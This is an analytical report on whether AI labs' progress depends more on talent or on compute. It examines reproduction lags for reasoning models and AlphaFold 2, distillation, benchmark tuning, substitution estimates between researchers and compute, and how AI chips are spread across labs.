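Six organisations released reasoning models within half a year. Before then, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have led such an effort, because no other lab had released a reasoning model. If each of the six needed three to five leads, 18 to 30 people learned the job in that time. A count of proven leads in summer 2024 would have missed nearly all of them.

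Release dates can overstate how long a rival took to reproduce a result. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced o1's method about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. If that is true, Anthropic then spent five months on other work before selling a model that used the method.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best documented of these models, because DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 and a fuller version in the journal *Nature* that September. The team started from V3, a model it had just finished pretraining, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the program gave answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The training software then compared each reward with those of the rest of the group:

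*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, four of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The software trains the model to make answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how well an answer should do. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model, which saves a lot of compute.

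With this training alone, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from about 16 percent to over 70. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To fix this, the team started again with a few thousand well-written examples and repeated the RL training. They used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 more examples, trained V3 on those, and then did a last round of RL. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for the full version of o1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored lower than o1, at 71.5 percent compared with 75.7.

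The extra training cost about $294,000 in chip time, according to the *Nature* paper. Training V3 itself had cost about $5.6 million, on 2,048 chips. Neither figure includes staff, failed experiments or the price of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took a total of 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek's original report lists 18 core contributors.

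DeepSeek had a head start, having described the group-comparison method in a paper on mathematical models in February 2024, seven months before o1 first appeared. So the 130 days measure only how quickly a team already working on RL could finish the job. On the other hand, OpenAI didn't release the full o1 until December 5, 2024, so R1 came only 46 days after the model it roughly matched.

Once DeepSeek had published its method, others needed far less time. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues trained a small model that learned to check its own work in a similar way. They used a simple number game and spent about $30 on computing. Their model was far from the frontier, but the result shows that the basic idea was easy to reproduce once people knew it.

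### The academic copy of AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 provides the same kind of test outside language models, with a university group as the follower. Google DeepMind's system, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, won a prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020. Seven months later, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which came close. Epoch AI estimates from a published chart that the average scores were 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2 and 80.3 percent for RoseTTAFold.

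Baker's group knew only the outline of DeepMind's design, such as the general type of network and that it predicted shapes directly from sets of related proteins. DeepMind published the details on the day RoseTTAFold appeared. The group trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch estimates was about half the compute that AlphaFold 2 needed. The ten-point gap may therefore be due partly to less compute and partly to training tricks that DeepMind had not yet described.

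Closing the gap completely took longer. In 2022, about a year after DeepMind published its method, a group led from Columbia University released OpenFold, a version trained from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind had published its prediction code but not its training code, so the group had to write the training code itself.

Baker's group had worked on protein structure for more than two decades and had come second to DeepMind in the contest. The case shows that capable people existed outside DeepMind, but they came from the small community that already specialised in the problem.

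### From founding to a competitive model

Before it can copy a method, a new company must assemble the staff and software that an existing lab already has. The time from its founding to its first competitive model therefore tests whether enough capable people are available to hire. A model counts as competitive in the table if it scored close to the best public models of its time.

| Company | Founded | First competitive model | Months | Founders and staff | Compute |
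|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 | Fewer than about 200 people, mostly young and trained in China | 2,048 chips for the base model |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 22 | Founder had done research at Google and Meta; about 300 staff by late 2025 | Not published |
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | Elon Musk and 11 others, most of them from leading AI labs | A cluster of 100,000 chips, later doubled |
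| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude 3, March 2024 | About 37 | Founders from OpenAI | Not published |

The dates involve some judgement. DeepSeek started in July 2023, but it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had been buying AI chips and hiring engineers for years. Anthropic looks slow partly because it had no finished GPT-4 to aim at for its first two years, and because it chose not to release a capable chatbot it had in 2022.

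xAI and Anthropic fit the idea that ability is rare, since experienced researchers from the leading labs founded both. Moonshot fits it to some extent. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote two influential papers on language models in 2019 with Zihang Dai, who later helped found xAI. It is striking that two authors of the same papers turn up at two of the four companies. DeepSeek is the exception, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from finance and had never worked at a frontier lab.

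A table of successes is misleading without the companies that have not succeeded. Inflection, whose founders included two leading figures from DeepMind, took 24 months to produce a model close to GPT-4, which was a year old by then. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff less than two weeks later. Researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in April 2023, and ten months later the company had a model that ranked second only to GPT-4 in its own tests. Mistral did not keep that position, and Raschka ranks Moonshot ahead of Mistral and all other open-weight developers in December 2026.

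Some newer start-ups have even more experienced founders. Former OpenAI leaders started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. Two researchers from DeepMind founded Reflection AI in 2024 and later raised $2 billion to build open-weight frontier models. But the top five models Mantell and Stewart listed in October 2026 all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best American open-weight model that December was Amazon's, not Reflection's.

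These companies are not all failures. Safe Superintelligence has said that it won't sell anything before it has built a safe superintelligence, and Thinking Machines began with a service for adjusting other developers' open-weight models. Still, experienced founders and billions of dollars don't guarantee a competitive model within two years. The four successes took between one and a half and three years, but a fairer estimate, which includes the other companies, is that about half of well-known attempts produce a competitive model in that time.

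### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a company can catch up without people from the leading labs, so its researchers' backgrounds matter. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. They found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had gone back to China.

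This agrees with Liang's own account. He told Chinese reporters in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had returned from overseas, and that the company mostly hired recent graduates and people a few years into their careers.

DeepSeek's success suggests that people who never worked at OpenAI or Google can train such models. But the study relies on author lists, which don't show how much each person contributed, so a handful of unusually gifted people could have led the other 200. Even if they did, no list of proven leads included them in 2023, and they learned the work at a company that happened to own the chips.

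The study also can't show how much the researchers learned indirectly. DeepSeek's staff had read years of papers from American labs, and some had interned at foreign companies' labs in China. They might also have learned from the American models themselves, which is a more serious problem for the measured lags.

### How much distillation explains

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a follower reproduce some of a leader's results without working out how the leader got them. A short lag may therefore reflect access to the leader's model rather than the skill of the follower's staff.

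In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is conclusive, since the official has a policy to defend and the developers have a reputation to protect.

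Epoch AI estimates that distillation might reduce a follower's compute needs several-fold. Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on R1's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 79.8 for R1, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its recipe included more than distillation, so distillation can account for at most a sixfold saving.

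The amount of data needed is modest. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens.

But a follower can't get everything through distillation. A small model can't hold all the knowledge in a large one, and leaders can withhold their best models. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests they were tuned for than in general use. Epoch, drawing on Lambert, notes that a model usually needs its own large-scale RL training to reason well across many kinds of task, and the follower must build the tasks, scoring and software for that training.

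The o1 case is useful because OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, so rivals could copy its answers but not the steps that led to them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek said in the material published with its *Nature* paper that it had not done so on purpose, though V3's web training data may have included text written by OpenAI's models. Distillation can't fully explain R1, because the early version learned to reason from problems with checkable answers, and Pan's group got a similar effect on a tiny scale.

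### Tuned scores, hired recipes and unreleased models

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and they can tune a model to do well on them. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the effect for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model roughly matched American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public.

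V4 Pro's results varied greatly by subject. On three mathematics contests, it scored 96 to 97 percent, while GPT-5.5, the leading model, scored 96 to 100 percent. Tests this easy no longer distinguish good models from better ones. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. In CAISI's combined rating, V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

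Other unfamiliar tests give similar results. CAISI found GLM-5.2 (June 2026) about as capable as GPT-5.2 (December 2025), a lag of six months. When Epoch's staff gave models 11 tasks from their own jobs, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed Kimi K3 well below the latest leading models in cybersecurity, though Lambert, writing in Interconnects, judged it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since R1.

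Benchmarks also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compares open and closed models with a different set of tests for each period. The four it uses for 2022 to 2024 include simple multiple-choice questions, which would be of little use for comparing current models. A long series of lags based on one old test would make followers appear to be catching up even if they weren't.

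Hiring also makes lags harder to interpret. If a company catches up because it recruited someone from the leader, its success isn't evidence that outsiders can do the work. According to 36Kr's article, carried by 华尔街见闻, Tencent has put star researchers from Silicon Valley, such as Yao Shunyu, in charge of whole teams. Recruiters tell candidates at OpenAI that they are one of several hundred top researchers there but could run the whole effort in China. ByteDance's model team lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025, and those departures must have spread its methods too.

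A hire weakens the evidence from a short lag only if the person came from the lab being matched. The researcher who went from Zhipu to Moonshot could have helped Moonshot overtake Zhipu, but he couldn't have brought Anthropic's methods. So the first thing to check is whether the follower's leads had worked at the lab it matched, and for how long.

The last problem is that labs don't release models as soon as they have them. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning called Q*, and later reporting linked it to o1. If OpenAI had the central idea by then, R1 was about 14 months behind rather than four. But followers also hold models back. The true lag is the gap between releases plus the leader's delay minus the follower's, and outsiders usually know neither delay.

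### Correcting one lag step by step

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example because its dates are clear. The aim is to estimate how far behind Moonshot would be if it had used no distillation and every lab had released its models without delay.

Raschka's figure is 93 days, counting to December 3. The lag is 64 days if we count to the release of the weights on November 4, and 52 days if we count to October 23, when Moonshot announced the model and by which time Artificial Analysis had tested it.

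The next correction, for familiar tests, adds 60 to 120 days to the lag. Around mid-2026, Epoch's general index put open-weight models four months behind, while CAISI, which used harder and partly private tests, put GLM-5.2 six months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro eight. The difference of two to four months is a rough estimate of how much longer the lag is on such tests.

To account for unreleased models, we assume Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for zero to 60 days longer than Moonshot held back K3.1 Pro. This range is a guess, and other values are worth trying.

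The correction for distillation needs a way to turn saved compute into time. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor *d*, and the follower's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, then doing without distillation costs

*t* = ln *d* / ln *g* years

Effective compute grows because companies buy more chips and because better methods get more out of each one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates makes *g* about 7. If *d* is 3, the delay is ln 3 / ln 7, or 0.56 years (206 days). If Moonshot got nothing from distillation, *d* is 1 and the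 delay is zero.

| Step | Change in days | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka's lag on December 3 | | 93 |
| Count to the release of the weights | −29 | 64 |
| Count to the announcement | −12 | 52 |
| Use harder and partly private tests | +60 to +120 | 112 to 172 |
| Allow for unreleased models | 0 to +60 | 112 to 232 |
| Remove the benefit of distillation | 0 to +206 | 112 to 438 |

The corrected lag is between about four and 14 months, or about nine using the middle of each range. The high end is probably too high because distillation improves benchmark scores more than general ability, so using harder tests has already removed some of its benefit, which the table partly counts twice. Moonshot's compute may have grown faster or more slowly than the world's. The estimate is most sensitive to *d*, since a sixfold saving would add 336 days to the lag instead of 206.

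A nine-month lag is three times the headline figure. The difference matters a great deal for comparing the two countries' models, but much less for estimating how scarce talent is. If hardly anyone outside the leading labs could do this work, the lag should be many years, and none of these corrections makes it that long.

### Matching a result and getting there first

The lags are good evidence that there are enough competent people outside the leading labs to reproduce most of what those labs do within about a year. They are much weaker evidence that those people could have done it first. A follower knows that the result is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it, so it can skip most of the ideas that would have failed. OpenAI didn't know whether the approach behind o1 would work when it started, but by October 2024 every lab knew that it did.

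Lambert draws a similar distinction in Interconnects. He describes R1 as an extremely quick change of direction by DeepSeek, and K3 as Moonshot's successful scaling-up of known areas such as data, algorithms and tools, with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. Both took skill, but neither required the company to find the next important idea. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, the rules for predicting their performance from their size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

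That record doesn't prove that the leaders' researchers are better at finding ideas, because they had the most compute to search with, and Epoch itself thinks compute matters most in deciding who leads. Followers have also had good ideas. DeepSeek invented the group-comparison method behind R1 and a way to make models use much less memory, and other labs have used both. A fairer test of originality would count the methods that leaders adopted from followers and divide by the compute each side had for experiments. Nobody seems to have published such a count, and it would be difficult because leaders rarely reveal whose methods they use.

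Method lags also give a rough upper limit on how long a lab would need to restore an existing method after losing the team that developed it. Rivals rebuilt reasoning models in two to six months without OpenAI's code, data or records of failed experiments. If OpenAI had lost the whole o1 team just after the release, its remaining staff would still have had all of these, so they should have needed less time to restore the method. Reproduction lags don't measure how long they would have needed to come up with its successor.

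## Separate the effect of talent from the effect of compute

Labs with a lot of compute usually have well-known researchers too, because buying chips and hiring researchers both take money. When such a lab succeeds, either the compute or the researchers could be the reason. A standard formula from economics shows what one would need to know to separate the two effects.

### How easily researchers can make up for missing compute

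Let *K* be a lab's research compute, *L* its research labour and *Y* the research progress it makes in a year. The formula is

*Y* = [*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

The weight of compute is *a*, which is between 0 and 1. The parameter *r*, which is below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*). The inputs replace each other fairly easily when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1.

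In AI research, talent could plausibly both substitute for compute and depend on it. Researchers who are short of chips can design their experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. But they eventually have to test their ideas on real models, which still takes chips.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the lab starts with *K* = *L* = 1, so *Y* is also 1. It then doubles its researchers and buys no more chips. With *r* = 0.5 (σ = 2), progress rises to [0.5 + 0.5 × √2]² = 1.46. With *r* = −4 (σ = 0.2), it rises only to [0.5 + 0.5 × 2⁻⁴]^(−1/4) = 1.17.

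| Change in researchers, with compute fixed | Progress if σ = 2 | Progress if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many | 30 | 1.19 |
| Twice as many | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| Half as many | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| None | 0.25 | 0 |

When compute and researchers are hard to substitute for each other, adding researchers raises a lab's output little, but losing them lowers it more. With σ = 0.2, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 17 percent, while losing half of them lowers it by 41 percent. So a lab can be bottlenecked by compute and still be badly damaged if researchers leave.

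The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, which is a poor assumption for run leads. A good lead is probably better modeled as someone who gets more out of the same *K*, as in the calculation of star pay. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, measures research taste similarly, as compute efficiency relative to human experts.

Spending gives a first estimate of how much each input matters at the margin. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a lab minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. At Anthropic in the first half of 2026, pay was 26 percent of spending on staff and compute, though much of that compute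 served customers and many of the staff did no research. On these figures, 10 percent more researchers would raise research effort by about 3 percent, and 10 percent more compute by about 7 percent. Spending shares apply only to small changes, and the effect of a large one, such as a tenfold gap in compute, depends on σ.

### The estimate from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the one serious attempt to measure σ at frontier labs, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress without more chips, which also depends on σ.

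Their method relies on prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Here *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of compute. If wages rose 10 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab would use about 28 percent more compute per researcher with σ at 2.6, and the same amount as before with σ at zero.

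They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and chip prices from cloud rental rates. For wages, they used financial statements where they could and pieced together the rest from job advertisements and salary websites.

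They then fitted the formula in two ways. The raw-compute version uses research compute as *K* and gives σ = 2.58, which suggests that labs can replace compute with people quite easily. The frontier-experiments version instead uses the number of experiments a lab can run with its research compute at close to the size of its largest model. If research compute and the largest training run both grow fivefold, the number of experiments stays the same. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that people and experiments can't replace each other at all.

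Both results come from labs spending a growing share of their money on compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share is what we would expect if compute were replacing people. But training runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. When the price is measured per experiment, the same spending fits the view that labs couldn't replace experiments with people.

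History is evidence against hard substitution between researchers and raw compute. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-millionfold, and the number of researchers perhaps a few thousandfold. If σ were 0.2, extra chips would have become almost worthless long ago, yet labs keep buying them. Hard substitution is believable only if experiments have to get larger as models do.

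It is unclear whether small experiments show what works at much larger scales. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for this reason, and notes that small experiments may reveal little. The K2 Team, however, settled an important choice for its flagship model by testing three small ones.

A more basic problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 percent. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the years.

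The problem is worst for the frontier-experiments version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input that matters, never varies in the data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which probably explains most of the nearly perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

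Chips became cheaper, wages rose and training runs grew at all four labs in the same years, so even with better records it would be very hard to tell which trend made them use more compute per person. The 27 observations therefore contain far less information than 27 independent ones would. The method also assumes that every lab could buy as many chips as it wanted at the going price, but a lab that has to wait for chips hasn't freely chosen its ratio of compute to people. A convincing estimate would need many labs that faced different prices at the same time, which is difficult because there are few labs.

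A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive and suggested better tests. Ideally, a lab would give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper test is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. In the example above, a manager would answer the question about researchers with 46 percent if the lab had σ = 2, and 17 percent if it had σ = 0.2.

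### What researchers say they lack

In 2023, CSET published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. The researchers named talent more often than compute as important to a project's success, as what they would spend extra money on, and as what limited their choice of projects. Most academics didn't consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

That survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered AI researchers in general, few of whom trained anything near the frontier, and training runs have grown enormously since. The heaviest users of compute were an exception to the overall pattern. They worried more about access to compute and more often put it at the top of their budgets, which is the most relevant finding for frontier labs.

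Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee while compute for experiments grew at its usual rate. Most said the main limit would be compute, because of the time needed to run experiments. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

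Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress with 900 times as much labour ranged from about two to 20 times. If compute and labour have equal weight in the formula, a twofold speed-up implies that σ is about 0.5, and a twentyfold one implies about 0.93. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the range is 0.64 to 1.15. All four values lie between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. These values may be too low, because 900 times as many workers would duplicate some of each other's work, which would reduce the speed-up even if people could replace compute easily.

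The five disagreed about research taste. One thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better could matter a great deal. One also said that talent limits fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for particular uses) more than compute does. The relative importance of talent and compute may therefore differ between pretraining and later stages.

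A larger set of interviews gave similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews and data in five.

Both sets of interviews were about a future in which AI systems supply much or all of the research labour. Compute is bound to look scarce when labour is assumed to be abundant, so the interviews don't show that compute is the tighter limit today. They are better evidence that σ is not very high, because interviewees who thought labour could easily replace experiments would have predicted a much larger speed-up.

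### Labs with much compute and labs with little

Actual labs provide another test, as long as we don't call a team strong just because it succeeded. The table therefore sorts teams by whether their leaders had previously worked on leading models. "Much" compute means hundreds of thousands of chips.

| | Leaders with frontier experience | Leaders mostly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Much compute | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead; Meta after mid-2025 came close; xAI had one competitive model and then slipped | Meta before mid-2025 fell behind; Amazon was about six months behind in December 2026 |
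| Little compute | Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI have no leading public model | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are months behind |

Every leader has both compute and experience, as one would expect if neither easily replaces the other. More surprisingly, the best results with little compute come from teams without frontier experience. This is partly because Safe Superintelligence doesn't intend to release ordinary products. Some of the labels are also debatable, since Moonshot's founder had done research at Google and Meta, and Meta's earlier team had trained several large models.

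#### Meta before and after its hiring drive

Meta comes closest to a before-and-after experiment. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version roughly matched the leading closed models on many benchmarks. This was probably due more to a lot of compute than to efficient methods. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, and the version it released did far worse there. It never released the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth.

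That summer, Meta made its famous offers to researchers and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work began 14 months before October 2026, in about August 2025. *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the group's first model on April 8, 2026, eight months into the overhaul, and *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* followed in July.

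By September, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had ranked the strongest version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). At the time, only Meta's partners could use that version.

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on October 12. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview with Fried, whose article *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) noted that independent testing was still to come. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

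Second place may overstate Meta's position. Chen doesn't mention Claude Fable 5.1, which had been ahead of Meta a month earlier, and none of the top five models on Epoch AI's own index that October were Meta's. The scores also can't show progress over time. Wonder Full scored 56, lower than the smaller Muse Spark 1.3's 62, so the index's scale must have changed. A safer claim is that Meta went from well behind to within a few months of the lead in a little over a year.

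Meta also gave its frontier researchers far more compute, so this is weaker evidence for the value of talent than it would be if only the people had changed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta used only about half of its AI chips for frontier work and the rest to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Late that year Meta shifted its priorities to frontier AI, promised the new group "industry-leading levels of compute" and began renting more compute from other companies. It trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power.

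Meta attributes much of the improvement to scale. In its announcement, it credits Wonder Full's better results on unfamiliar tasks to a larger and stronger base model. Mark Zuckerberg also described Wonder as "much larger and more advanced", according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

One of Meta's smaller models is better evidence of skill. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 on its index at a third of the cost per task. The two models have the same basic price per token, so most of the saving must come from Ember using fewer tokens. However, Ember had much less knowledge and declined to answer 64 percent of the questions on a knowledge test. Comparing the training compute that Llama 4 and the Muse models needed to reach the same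 score would help measure what the new team added. This would remove the effect of extra chips on the final training run, but not on the experiments that led to it.

#### xAI and Amazon

xAI had experienced founders and a very large cluster when it caught up with Grok 3, but Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, and no xAI model was among the top five in October 2026.

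In spring 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. xAI would probably not have rented chips to a competitor if chips were all it lacked. The deal shows that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers were the reason, because Anthropic also had far more paying customers to serve and xAI was planning to expand Colossus 2.

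Amazon is weak evidence about talent because its researchers may be short of compute, even though the company owns a vast number of chips. Amazon builds its own AI chips, runs one of the largest cloud businesses and hired Adept's founders, yet its Ergo model still trails the leaders. But it rents out much of its compute. At the end of 2025, its Indiana campus alone held chips for Anthropic equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Amazon's own model developers had, and the evidence will stay weak until somebody publishes that figure.

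### Whether a tenfold compute gap outweighs talent

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. It considered three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute much more than it helps the leaders.

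Epoch sees no reason to expect labs with less compute to be better at inventing new methods. Richer labs can run more experiments, and some methods save more compute the larger the model is. Richer labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The best counterargument is that a shortage of compute forces a lab to be efficient, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

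Rich labs can also copy poor ones, since they read what poor labs publish. Copying hasn't removed the need for experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on them than on final training runs. Epoch thinks the several-fold saving from distillation probably wouldn't close a tenfold gap.

The formula shows how much this depends on σ. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a lab has a tenth of its rival's compute. With σ = 2, it would need 2.8 times as many equally good researchers to match the rival. With σ = 1, it would need ten times as many. With σ = 0.2, no number of researchers would get it beyond 12 percent of the rival's progress.

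Lags between labs provide a separate check. The formula that converted distillation's savings into time also works for a gap in compute. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute is ln 10 / ln *g* years behind when their methods are equally good, or ln(10/3) / ln *g* years behind when distillation makes up a factor of three. The table shows the lag at several growth rates. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, faster than chips are being added worldwide. Estimates of how fast methods improve also vary, from about threefold to tenfold a year.

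| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Expected lag | Expected lag with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 14 months | 7 months |
| 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 7 months | 4 months |

American government testers put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 six months behind. Compute and distillation alone predict a lag of four to seven months, so a shortage of talent at Zhipu could explain at most about two months. It probably explains less, because Anthropic's tenfold compute lead was over Zhipu and MiniMax *combined*, and its lead over Zhipu alone was larger.

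The close match is partly luck, because the calculation relies on a guess about distillation and uses total spending on compute in place of training compute. It also can't count good methods that Zhipu copied as an effect of talent. Still, a large difference in ability between American and Chinese researchers is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

The strongest evidence against Epoch's view is that Meta, xAI and Amazon had plenty of money and chips and fell behind anyway. These cases show that compute isn't enough, but they involve much smaller gaps in compute. At the growth rates in the table, having half the leader's compute sets a lab back only two to four months. A better team, or one bad decision about a training run, could easily outweigh that. So compute probably decides which labs can compete at all, while talent and organisation have much more influence on how those labs rank.

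### How concentrated compute really is

The world's AI chips are spread beyond a few labs. If a few labs owned nearly all of them, a shortage of experienced people would follow almost automatically. The table gives rough figures from Epoch AI for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. Google DeepMind's and Meta's numbers are about half of what their parent companies had, because the rest goes to cloud customers and other products.

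| Lab | Compute available, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | just under 2 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| World total in operation | 12 to 16 million |

The five labs together had around 6.5 million, or 40 percent of the higher world total. OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 percent. Meta as a whole owned more chips than OpenAI rented, so Meta's frontier researchers were short of compute before its hiring drive partly because the company was using its chips for other work.

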